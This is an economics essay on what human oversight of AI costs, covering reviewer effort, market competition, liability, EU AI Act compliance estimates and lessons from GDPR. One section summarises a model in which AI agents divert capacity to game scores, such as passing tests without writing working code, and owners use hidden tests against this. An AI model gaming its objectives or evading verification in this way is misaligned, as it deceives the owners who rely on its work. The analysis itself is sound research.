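The result depends heavily on how much people learn from checking correct answers. The paper shows that the required share rises with the AI's reliability unless people learn exactly as much from checking a correct answer as from finding an error. But the rise may be small. If people learn half as much from a correct answer, the required share in this example rises from about 15% at a 10% error rate to about 17% at a 0.1% error rate.

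### When r and d can't be set separately

If r is constant, a firm that counts only money reviews decisions as long as the error rate is above r / (d × L). If the firm has to motivate the reviewer, the cutoff depends on the contract. For a $100 loss and e = 0.5, a firm that pays per correct output stops reviewing when the error rate falls below about 9.8%, while a firm that uses planted errors stops at 0.5%, counting only the bonus. Two firms with the same AI and reviewers could therefore make opposite choices.

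Many firms pay reviewers by the hour, and in this model a reviewer with no bonus makes no effort at all. Real reviewers do catch errors, so something else must motivate them, and how long their effort lasts depends partly on what that is. A reviewer who cares about the harm done by errors behaves as if R were positive, so effort still falls in proportion to p. One who would feel a missed error as a $50 loss works at 0.5 when the AI errs on 1% of outputs and at 0.05 when it errs on 0.1%. A reviewer who takes pride in checking properly, whatever the outcome, doesn't slacken as errors become rarer. Wharton's summary asserts that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails, and experiments covered later test this claim.

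If effort does fall, a firm can also fail a quality standard while reviewing every decision. In the earlier example based on Azevedo's formula, reviewers who caught 80% of errors had to check 75% of decisions to cut the error rate from 5% to 2%. If they caught only 40%, they would have to check 150% of decisions, which is impossible. Even with every decision reviewed, 3% would still be wrong, and the drop in detection would not show up in the firm's payroll or review rate.

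## When oversight survives competition in formal models

A check can pay for itself and still lose a firm its customers, if the customers look only at the price. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction concerns firms that compete, so testing it takes a market with at least two of them. Suppose that one firm has a person review every decision and the other reviews nothing. Both use the same AI at the same cost a, and both sell at cost. (The comparison would not change if each added the same percentage markup.)

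### Buyers who look only at the price

Economists measure how readily buyers switch between sellers by the elasticity of substitution. If it is 3, a firm whose price rises by 1% relative to its rival's loses about 3% of its sales and 2% of its revenue relative to the rival. The reviewing firm's revenue, as a fraction of its rival's, is then

((a + r) / a)^(1 − 3) = (a / (a + r))².

If r is $2 and a is $1, the reviewing firm charges three times as much as its rival and earns 1/9, or 11%, of the rival's revenue. If a falls to one cent, the reviewing firm charges 201 times as much and earns 0.0025% of the rival's revenue, or $25 for every million dollars. These results support Kulveit and colleagues' argument, provided that review costs the same for every decision. If review instead costs two dollars for every dollar of AI work, the reviewing firm still earns 11% of its rival's revenue, however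 cheap the AI gets.

If buyers see the two firms as less alike, perhaps because they trust one brand or dislike changing suppliers, the elasticity might be 1.5. The reviewing firm would then earn 58% of its rival's revenue when a is $1 and 7% when a is one cent.

The formula also assumes that buyers respond to the ratio of the two prices. That assumption fits a company that buys decisions in bulk and would buy many more at a lower price, such as a website that screens comments. Someone with a single insurance claim probably cares about the difference in dollars, which stays at $2 while the ratio rises from 3 to 201. If buyers respond to the difference, the reviewing firm keeps the same share of customers as AI gets cheaper.

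### Buyers who bear the errors

Now suppose buyers bear the damage from errors and know how often each firm makes them. They compare the full cost of a decision, which is the price plus the expected loss. In the earlier example, an uncaught error costs $100 and reviewers catch 80% of errors. If a is one cent and the AI errs on 5% of decisions, the full cost is $3.01 with review and $5.01 without. At a 1% error rate, it is $2.21 with review and $1.01 without.

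The table assumes that buyers respond to the full cost as they did to the price, with an elasticity of 3. It shows their total spending on the reviewing firm's decisions, including losses, as a percentage of their spending on its rival's decisions.

| AI cost a | Buyers look only at the price | Buyers bear errors, 5% error rate | Buyers bear errors, 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 11% | 225% | 39% |
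| $0.10 | 0.23% | 271% | 23% |
| $0.01 | 0.0025% | 277% | 21% |

When buyers look only at the price, the reviewing firm's market share collapses as AI gets cheaper. When buyers bear the cost of errors, its share levels off, because the expected loss from errors doesn't fall and soon makes up much of buyers' total cost. The reviewing firm has the larger share whenever the error rate is above the break-even rate of 2.5%. Below that rate, its share shrinks, but it keeps some customers because not everyone switches to the cheaper firm at an elasticity of 3.

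The result depends on how much of the loss buyers take into account. If they count only half of it, the two firms cost the same at a 5% error rate, $2.51 each, and if they count less than half, the unreviewed firm is cheaper. Often the loss falls on someone outside the transaction. When an employer buys a hiring system, for example, the applicants the system wrongly rejects bear the loss. The employer may know the error rate precisely and still prefer the cheaper system.

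*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar result about jobs. In its model, firms automate more than would be best for them jointly, even though they know exactly how automation lowers workers' incomes and therefore spending on the firms' products.

### Buyers who cannot tell the firms apart

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can ruin a market, using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. This lowers the average quality, so buyers offer less, and more owners of decent cars withdraw.

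Review is hidden in the same way. Suppose the AI errs on 5% of decisions and buyers bear the losses, but they can't tell which firm reviews. Both firms start by charging $3, so the careful firm makes 99 cents on each decision and its rival makes $2.99. The rival can cut its price to $2 and still make $1.99, but the careful firm would lose money at that price. Buyers see no difference between the services, so they take the cheaper one. The careful firm has to stop reviewing or leave the market, and competition among the remaining firms pushes the price towards one cent. Buyers then bear a full cost of $5.01 instead of $3.01, although they would have paid $2 more to a firm they knew to be careful. The careful firm can't prove its care by charging more, because a careless firm can charge the same and keep the $2 it saves on review.

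Large buyers can learn from experience, but a person with one claim learns almost nothing. A company that buys 1,000 decisions will see about 50 errors from the careless firm and ten from the careful one, if the errors come to light soon enough.

Careful firms might instead publish evidence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in the early 1980s that when firms can prove their quality, buyers assume the worst of any firm that stays silent, so nearly every firm discloses. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, doubts that this argument holds for AI. AI companies that compete for users may gain more from signs of trustworthiness, such as fluent and confident answers, than from evidence that users can check. Proof of review is also hard to produce, because an approval log shows that someone approved a decision but not that they read it.

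Certification can supply the missing evidence. In the example, buyers would pay up to $4 more for a decision they knew someone had reviewed, and the review costs $2. A trusted certificate that costs less than $2 per decision would therefore keep the careful firm in business. False certificates reduce that margin. If a quarter of certified firms don't review, a certified decision saves buyers $3 on average. If half don't, it saves them $2, which just covers the cost of the review.

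Liability works without informing buyers. If firms must compensate buyers for every uncaught error, a firm that reviews has an expected cost of $3.01 and a firm that doesn't has one of $5.01, so buyers can compare firms on price alone. But courts have to trace the harm to the firm, and the firm has to be able to pay. A firm that could pay only 40 cents of every dollar it owed would have an expected cost of $2.01 without review and $2.41 with it. Such firms would then skip review and undercut firms that could pay in full.

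A mandate removes the competitive disadvantage of review by making every firm pay for it. At a 5% error rate, buyers gain $2 per decision compared with a market of careless firms. At 1% they lose $1.20, so a mandate that made sense at first can become wasteful as the AI improves. Firms also have a reason to evade the mandate, since a firm with 10,000 decisions saves $20,000 by skipping review. If inspectors visit only one firm in twenty, the fine must be at least $400,000 to remove the temptation.

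### Making the user or the developer liable

A firm that uses AI usually buys it from a developer, so lawmakers have to choose whether to hold the firm or the developer liable. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare the two choices. In their model, the user is a professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, who can take a safe option that pays nothing or a risky one that pays well but sometimes harms other people. An AI recommends one of the two. Its recommendation is right if the AI is reliable and random if it is hallucinating. The user can pay to double-check a recommendation, which exposes a hallucination with a certain probability.

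Suppose the risky option pays $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $300 of harm. A check costs $10 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. If the user is liable and has no reputation at stake, De Chiara and colleagues' formulas imply that the user checks favourable recommendations when the AI is right between 59% and 87.5% of the time. Below that range, the user takes the safe option whatever the AI recommends, and above it, the user follows favourable recommendations without checking. If the check costs $1, the user keeps checking until the AI is right 98.75% of the time.

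De Chiara and colleagues prove that a liable user checks exactly as much as is best for society, because all the consequences fall on the user. If the developer is liable and the user's reputation counts for little, the user never checks. Concern for reputation restores some checking. If a harmful outcome would cost the user $250 in lost reputation, the user checks when the AI is right between 57% and 75% of the time under developer liability, and between 67% and 96% under user liability. Developer liability therefore produces too little checking of accurate AI, and it can produce too much checking of inaccurate AI. At 60% accuracy, for example, the user checks under developer liability, while a liable user would take the safe option without checking.

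Lawmakers still have a reason to choose developer liability, because a developer who bears no liability won't invest in making the AI more accurate than the freely available technology. Users can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so they won't pay more for it. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between more careful users and more accurate AI. De Chiara and colleagues favour user liability only where checking is critical, and developer liability once the freely available technology is good enough to use unchecked. They also consider holding users liable unless they checked, an option that makes ordinary user liability worthwhile in even fewer cases. Under that rule, courts would have to establish whether the user checked.

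Two of their results are counterintuitive. Improving the available technology can do harm by ending checks that are still worthwhile, and improving people's ability to check can lead the developer to make a less accurate AI.

Their model has one user and one developer, so no rival can undercut a careful user. Together with the two-firm market model, it suggests that liability can protect review from competition over a limited range of error rates, and that the cost of review determines where that range ends.

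### Enough reviewers

The reviewing firm's advantage also depends on what reviewers cost once many firms want them. At a 5% error rate, a check prevents $4 of losses, so the reviewing firm stays ahead until r reaches $4. If competent reviewers are scarce, firms bid up their pay until r is close to $4. Firms then check only some decisions, and the reviewers collect most of the benefit. The firm can also lose its advantage if reviewers become less skilled, since a $2 check gives it no advantage once they catch only 40% of errors.

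Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, give a reason to expect such a loss. In their model, people need both general knowledge, which their community shares, and knowledge of their own situation. When people learn, they also add to the shared stock. Accurate advice from AI agents weakens the incentive to learn, so the stock shrinks. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off on balance, while very accurate AI makes them worse off, and the stock of general knowledge has a tipping point. The market does not correct this, because individuals have no incentive to consider the shared stock when they decide how much to learn. The model covers learning in general, so applying it to reviewers is an inference, but firms recruit reviewers from the same population.

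### Prices as a restraint on AI agents

The two-firm market treats the AI's error rate as given. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, lets it depend on prices. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models a whole economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent can use the capacity for productive work or divert some of it to an unauthorised task that raises a score, such as passing tests without writing the software the owner needs. The agent chooses the amount of diverted capacity, x, to maximise

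(share of profit the firm expects to keep) × profit + ψ × log(1 + x / x₀).

Here ψ is the weight the agent puts on the score, and x₀ controls how fast the benefit of further diversion falls. The agent diverts capacity until the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit equals the gain in its score.

Falling wages discourage the agents from diverting more. If all agents divert more, workers have a smaller amount of useful AI to work with, so firms want to hire fewer people. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until everyone has a job again. Cheaper labour raises the profit from an additional unit of useful AI, so an agent gives up more profit by diverting it. This deters the agent only because it cares about profit to some extent.

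Diversion also weakens the discipline by raising the probability of a common loss that destroys part of the whole economy's output. The loss reduces profits but not the agents' scores, so agents that expect it have less reason to do productive work. They divert more, which makes the loss more likely. In one of Pinter's numerical examples, the economy can settle with agents diverting 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The marginal value of useful AI is five times as high at 87% as at 3%. But firms at 87% expect to keep only about 2% of their profits, compared with 86% at 3%, so the agents still prefer to pursue their scores.

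Pinter then lets owners buy verification, for instance hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad code. Verification at level s reduces the agent's weight on the score from ψ to ψ × e^(−s), and it costs the firm an amount proportional to s². The firm pays this once, however much it produces, so it is closest to a cost per system. The first small amount of verification costs almost nothing, so any firm whose agents divert capacity buys some. This cost assumption therefore rules out the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which competition removes oversight altogether. If verification had a substantial minimum cost, some owners might buy none.

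Even so, extra verification does not always make people better off. When a single firm verifies more, its agent does more useful work at the going wage. When all firms verify more, they all want more workers, so wages rise and useful AI becomes less profitable at the margin. Agents then divert more, which undoes part of the improvement. Each owner buys verification expecting the full improvement, so without common risk, owners would buy slightly too much, and a small coordinated cut would help. With common risk, verification also protects other firms, which its buyer ignores, so owners may buy too much or too little depending on which effect is larger.

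In Pinter's example, a coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification has a clearer result, because it makes the common loss less likely without reducing useful output. Owners choose 1.196 units of capacity and a verification level of 0.812. Verification takes about 27% of their spending on the two, yet their agents still divert 0.443 units, or 37% of capacity. If every firm raises its verification level by 0.01 and cuts its capacity by 0.0054 units, total spending barely changes and diversion falls by about 0.0055 units. The economy therefore gives up only capacity that agents would have diverted.

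Pinter proves that such a shift raises welfare if there is some common risk, the agents initially divert some capacity, and the feedback from risk to diversion is not too strong. The proof holds even if verification is expensive, but it assumes that the cost rises smoothly with s, so that firms can trade a little capacity for a little verification. Pinter also cautions that a subsidy for verification would generally lead firms along a different path. Pinter calls verification "costly human control", but in the model it uses money and no workers. If people did the verifying, firms that verified more would compete for the same fixed workforce, and the effect on wages would probably be larger.

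Pinter asked four language models for plausible parameter values for a simpler version of the model without verification. Their central answers imply that agents divert 1% to 6.6% of capacity and that the annual chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%. These figures are language models' guesses about AI systems, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

### Races in which safety costs speed

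In a race, the slower competitor loses everything, whereas a firm in a market can lose some customers and carry on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A winner with safety level s avoids disaster with probability s. "Enmity", also between 0 and 1, measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe victory at 1, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus the enmity.

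When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can work out how safe it can be without being overtaken. Suppose it is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the other team can overtake it only by going below 0.2, which would make its payoff from winning less than 0.2. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, so the trailing team has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose any more safety, the trailing team would overtake. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In this example, the chance of disaster is 60%. With an enmity of 1 it would be 80%, and with no enmity the leader could be perfectly safe.

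Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger of an AI race. Better information can too, because teams that know one another's capabilities can calculate how much risk they need to take to win. In Akerlof's car market, by contrast, better information protects the careful firm because buyers can use it to avoid bad cars.

In the model, safety reduces speed, and each unit of safety lowers capability by one unit. If that reduction were half as large, the leader in the example could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. A fall in the dollar cost of AI does not change this trade-off, but faster ways of checking do.

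In later models by Robert Trager and co-authors, competitors divide their effort between safety and performance. When safety methods improve, competitors can shift effort to performance, which cancels part of the gain in safety. Wages have a similar effect on verification in Pinter's model economy.

### The price of oversight in models of lost influence

Several authors have tried to formalise the loss of human influence, but most leave out the cost of oversight. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. It centres on decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves.

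In a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. They distinguish it from human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part, and from AI agenda control, in which people still vote but an AI chooses the options. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions and the size and membership of the minimal ones. The process ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything.

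RAND's summary of the model mentions no cost of oversight, and the measures don't need one. Counting coalitions shows who holds power whether people left the committee because they were expensive or because a law removed them, so the measures can't predict whether competition will push people out. They also count anyone with the right to decide, however little effort that person puts in. An insurance handler who must approve every payout belongs to every coalition that can pay a claim, even if the handler no longer reads the files. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields and say that organisations should check whether they could restore human decision-making. Both would cost money, since an organisation has to keep people who know how to decide.

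*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, is about public institutions. Its argument depends on human judgment being an expensive bottleneck, but its equations contain no cost. The main equation gives the capacity for human judgment, C, from one year to the next:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused).

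D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates. If it delegates half of its decisions and still uses its capacity, that capacity shrinks by 4% a year and halves in 17 years. If it delegates everything and the capacity goes unused, the capacity shrinks by 17% a year and halves in under four years.

Capacity C can never grow, because the equation has no term for hiring or training. As long as the institution delegates some fixed share of its decisions, capacity eventually approaches zero whatever the rates. Sahoo tests slower and faster rates, which put the point of no return between 8 and 50 years away, and treats the unchanged endpoint as evidence of robustness, but all the tests use an equation that allows no recovery. If training added five points a year, on a scale where the original capacity is 100, capacity would settle at about 29 even with full delegation and disuse. Sahoo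 argues that rational institutions will not pay for that training, but does not model that decision.

The paper's historical evidence does not settle the question either. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a drop from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. Those percentages can't be right, since the government spent trillions of dollars in both years. A shift from prevention to emergency relief is also weak evidence of how institutions treat human review of AI.

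Hila includes a "verification burden" but gives it no value. In Hila's central game, two people each choose between using AI responsibly, which includes checking when necessary, and delegating with little scrutiny. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each person does better by delegating whatever the other does, so both delegate and end up worse off than if both had used AI responsibly.

Such a dilemma arises, for example, when two firms depend on each other's work and a check that costs a firm $2 prevents $4 of losses from its own work, $1 to itself and $3 to the other firm.

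| | Other firm reviews | Other firm does not review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | gains $2 | loses $1 |
| Firm does not review | gains $3 | gains nothing |

Each firm is better off not reviewing, but both would gain $2 if both reviewed. In general, the dilemma exists only if the review cost lies between the firm's own saving and the total saving:

λ × p × d × L < r < p × d × L.

The dilemma exists only when a check costs between $1 and $4. Below $1, both firms review even without rules, and above $4, reviewing costs the two firms more in total than it saves. Greater liability raises the lower end of this range, and when λ reaches 1 no dilemma is possible. The dilemma also disappears at a 1% error rate, because a check then prevents only 80 cents of losses. Hila's conclusion that delegation leads people into a collective trap therefore depends heavily on the cost of checking, even though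 the game only ranks the outcomes and doesn't measure them.

Hila also models "lock-in", in which people adopt full delegation because everyone else has. The benefit of a way of working is the quality of its results divided by its cost, plus a term that grows with the number of users. Hila expects quality to fall once delegation is common, because errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. But dividing by cost makes cheap methods almost unbeatable. When a is one cent and the AI errs on 5% of decisions, unreviewed work scores 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. Reviewed work, with 1% errors, scores 0.99 / 2.01, or about 0.5. If the formula subtracted costs and losses in dollars instead, reviewed work would win by $2 per decision, so the outcome depends on whether the model uses ratios or differences, as it did in the market where buyers looked only at the price.

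Hila is less pessimistic than the lock-in formula would suggest. A persistent minority of people who value checking could keep delegation from becoming universal, and institutions can change the payoffs with audits, disclosure rules and penalties. Lock-in could also break down by itself if products become indistinguishable and undetected errors pile up.

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a law paper, treats the erosion of oversight as a matter of time, without assuming anything about buyers. It holds that company boards and other human overseers will remain essential only while people are at least competitive at some tasks, including monitoring. But people who are worse monitors than AI overall can still be worth paying, as in the earlier example of an AI checker that shares blind spots with the system it checks.

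## Oversight as a fixed cost per system: entry, firm size and market concentration

In the two-firm market, the reviewing firm lost customers because each reviewed decision cost it $2 more. If a firm instead pays only a fixed yearly sum F for audits, documentation, monitoring tools and safety staff, each additional decision costs it the same as it costs a rival with no oversight. But the firm still has to earn back F, which is harder if it makes few decisions to spread the cost over.

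Volume also determines whether such oversight pays for itself. Suppose F is $1 million a year, the AI errs on 1% of decisions, an error costs the firm $100, and monitoring prevents 80% of the losses. Monitoring saves 80 cents per decision, so it pays for itself above 1.25 million decisions a year. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the threshold rises to 12.5 million. Checking every decision at $2 each would lose money at both error rates, whatever the volume.

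### How many firms a market can support

Economists often study entry with a model that Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and the price settles where buyers take the whole amount. Suppose buyers spend a fixed total S on decisions each year, whatever the price. If all firms together sell Q decisions, the price is S / Q. A firm that sells q of them, at a cost of c each, makes a profit of

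q × S / Q − c × q − F.

When the firm sells one more decision, it earns the price but slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells. It therefore expands until

S / Q − q × S / Q² = c.

With N identical firms, q is Q / N, and the price works out at c × N / (N − 1). Each firm takes in S / N and spends a fraction 1 − 1 / N of it on producing decisions. The remaining fraction is 1 / N, so profit before fixed costs is S / N². New firms enter as long as this covers F, which gives

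N ≈ √(S / F).

The table uses S = $100 million and treats F as a firm's only fixed cost.

| Oversight cost F per firm | Number of firms | Price | Total spent on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 million | 20 | 1.05 × c | $5 million |
| $1 million | 10 | 1.11 × c | $10 million |
| $4 million | 5 | 1.25 × c | $20 million |
| $25 million | 2 | 2.00 × c | $50 million |

Raising F from $1 million to $4 million halves the number of firms and raises the price by 12.5%. Going from 20 firms to ten raises the price by less than 6%, while going from five to two raises it by 60%. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds the same pattern in a Cournot model of AI profits, with most of the change coming between monopoly and a small oligopoly. It also places several parts of the AI industry, from specialised chips to access to the most advanced models, much closer to concentrated oligopoly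 than to perfect competition. A new fixed cost could therefore do more harm in those parts of the industry than in a market with many firms.

*The AI Layoff Trap* uses the same entry rule and finds that free entry doesn't prevent excessive automation, because each of N firms bears only 1/N of the demand loss its own automation causes. By the same reasoning, market concentration strengthens one incentive for oversight. If an AI failure damages a whole industry's reputation, each firm bears a fifth of the damage in a market of five equal firms, but only a tenth in a market of ten.

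A review cost per decision leaves the number of firms unchanged, because it raises c, and c does not appear in S / N². Suppose a decision costs $1 to produce and ten firms must all add a $2 check. The price rises from $1.11 to $3.33 and buyers get 30 million decisions instead of 90 million, but each firm still earns $1 million before fixed costs. (If higher prices also cut total spending by a quarter, the market would support eight firms.)

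If one of the ten firms checks every decision and the others check none, its unit cost is $3 while the market price is about $1.13, so it sells nothing. If it alone pays $1 million for an audit, it sells as much as its rivals and earns $1 million less. Competition can therefore drive out per-decision review. The risk with a fixed cost is that requiring every firm to pay it will reduce competition.

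Competition can also drive out voluntary oversight when its cost is fixed. Suppose every firm needs $1 million a year to operate, and oversight costs another $3 million. If all firms must pay both, the market supports five. If oversight is optional and buyers can't see it, a sixth firm can enter without it, earn $2.8 million before fixed costs and pay only $1 million. Others follow until there are ten firms, and any that kept their oversight lose $3 million a year. Only a firm with some other advantage, such as lower costs or a better product, could keep paying for oversight.

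### What the EU's AI Act might cost

The best-known estimates of F concern the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems that could threaten someone's safety or livelihood. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated for the European Commission how much time firms would spend on the proposed rules. They estimated the cost per AI product of five requirements: training data, record-keeping, provision of information, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports their main estimate as 17% of the cost of investing in AI.

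SQ Magazine, a website that collects statistics second-hand, puts the annual cost for one AI model at about €29,277. Human oversight accounts for €7,764 of this, or 27%, and robustness and accuracy account for €10,733. If this total corresponds to the 17% in the headline result, the system itself costs about €172,000.

A sum of €7,764 might pay for designing a system's controls and training the people who can stop it, but it can't pay for much review. At €5 a check, it covers about 1,550 checks a year, and an insurer whose staff approve 1,000 claims a day would use it up on the second day. The estimate treats human oversight as a cost per system, so it is a poor guide to the cost of reviewing individual decisions. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), based on 15 interviews and a workshop, reports that human oversight is a recurring concern among people who have to apply the requirement.

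Most of the public dispute was about a different item, the quality management system, meaning a firm's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry think tank, estimated that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the Commission's study, replied that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center's figure is close to the top of that range plus one year's maintenance. CEPS added that only a firm without such a system would pay the full amount, and that later products would cost less. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left the item out because most companies that make AI systems already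 have one.

Suppose a firm's only fixed costs are €172,000 to build the system and €29,277 for compliance. Compliance then raises fixed costs by 17%, which, under the entry formula, reduces the number of firms by about 8%. If entrants must also set up a quality management system at the top of the CEPS range, first-year fixed costs rise to 3.5 times their original level and the number of firms falls by almost half. These larger effects apply mainly to start-ups, since an established maker of medical devices probably has the procedures already.

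The cost is comparatively tiny for the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that proposed rules for general-purpose models would add between 0.07% and 1.34% to the capital cost of building one. The estimate assumed San Francisco salaries, five people working full-time for three months, and a second external evaluation after a failed first one. Even a 1.34% increase would reduce the number of firms in the formula by less than 1%.

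Standard Intelligence, a vendor of compliance services, published a cost model based on 2026 market rates. In the model, a small organisation with one high-risk system spends €350,000 in the first year, and a large one with 25 systems spends €2.88 million, or about €115,000 per system. If both had the same cost structure, these totals would imply a fixed cost of about €245,000 per firm plus €105,000 per system. A vendor has an interest in large estimates, so the relative costs may be more useful than the amounts.

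These are all forecasts. In 2025 the European Commission expected most of the high-risk rules, including human oversight, to apply from August 2026 or August 2027. The EU has since moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. According to a report published by the UK government, adding up compliance costs also leaves out later market effects, such as how much of the cost firms pass on to consumers. In the Cournot example, buyers pay 12.5% more when F quadruples, even though F is not part of the cost of each decision.

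### What earlier rules did to markets

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, lets researchers observe such effects. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018, appearing as a French user, and recorded which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down about 15% from 14.5.

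Johnson and colleagues found that concentration among the vendors rose by 17%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares, rose from 146 to 171, which is equivalent to going from 68 vendors of equal size to 58. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was 6% higher. Johnson and colleagues lacked a clean control group, and vendor use had been growing before the law, so they trust the one-week results most. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so the rebound may reflect weak enforcement as much as firms' success in absorbing the cost.

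The websites were the vendors' customers, and they chose which vendors to drop. They may have kept the large ones because those vendors had better products or seemed legally safer. Firms that buy AI could choose suppliers for the same reasons, so an oversight rule could concentrate the market even if small suppliers could afford to comply.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. In their model, developers launch an app if its expected revenue exceeds its development cost, and the GDPR raises the cost and lowers the revenue. The law also gives owners a reason to withdraw existing apps that earn too little to justify the cost of compliance. They found that about a third of the available apps left when the law took effect and that the rate of new entry fell by 47%. Apps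 launched afterwards had more use on average, as the model predicts when each app must cover a higher cost.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed, so the higher cost kept out apps that would have succeeded along with those that would have failed. The Cournot formula leaves out this loss because it assumes all firms' products are identical. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the GDPR reduces the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

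The researchers also had no unaffected group of apps for comparison. Entry began to fall before the law took effect, though they expect this of developers who look ahead. Entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely explanation for that decline, but the comparison with Apple doesn't cover exits. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. But 38% of the developers who relied on advertising also reported lower revenue, so the fall in entry can't be attributed to fixed costs alone.

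Audit rules for listed companies resemble proposed AI audits more closely. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, larger listed companies in the US had to pay an auditor to attest to their internal financial controls. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares first received extensions and later a permanent exemption. Iliev (2010) compared companies near that line and found that compliance reduced small firms' market value on balance. Ewens, Xiao and Xu, in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found that companies cluster just below such thresholds. They estimated that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company about 4% of its market value, but concluded that these costs explain only a small part of the decline in the number of listed companies.

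Effects on market structure can nevertheless exceed the direct cost of compliance. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) discusses Stephen Ryan's 2012 study of environmental rules for the US cement industry, which covered every plant from 1980 to 1998. Ryan estimated firms' costs before and after the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments and simulated the industry without the amendments. Cement plants have high fixed costs and few local competitors, so a rule that deters one entrant can matter more than what existing plants spend on equipment.

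The evidence on apps probably applies best to small firms that sell AI for hiring, credit or medicine, since they too launch many products with uncertain prospects. It applies poorly to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. The cement industry is a closer comparison for them because it also has high fixed costs and few firms. But if The Future Society's estimates are roughly right, compliance would add far too little to these companies' fixed costs to deter an entrant.

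### Size thresholds

Lawmakers can exempt small firms from a fixed cost. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Starting in 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risks and to assess their internal controls. No one has to review the model's individual decisions, so the audit is a cost per firm.

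Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York use the same revenue threshold. They describe Illinois as the only state to require an independent audit, but WTOP News (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

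Suppose the audit and the staff who prepare for it cost $5 million a year, a figure assumed for illustration. That is 50% of revenue for a start-up with $10 million, 1% for a developer just above the threshold, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Exempting developers below the threshold therefore removes most of the barrier to entry. It also gives a firm with revenue of $499 million a reason to stay below the threshold, as the listed companies did, although a developer whose revenue doubles every year is unlikely to hold back growth to save $5 million. A bigger problem may be that the maximum penalties are lower than the assumed cost of complying. Levi and colleagues give them as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that skipped the audit might still lose customers or face penalties for several violations at once.

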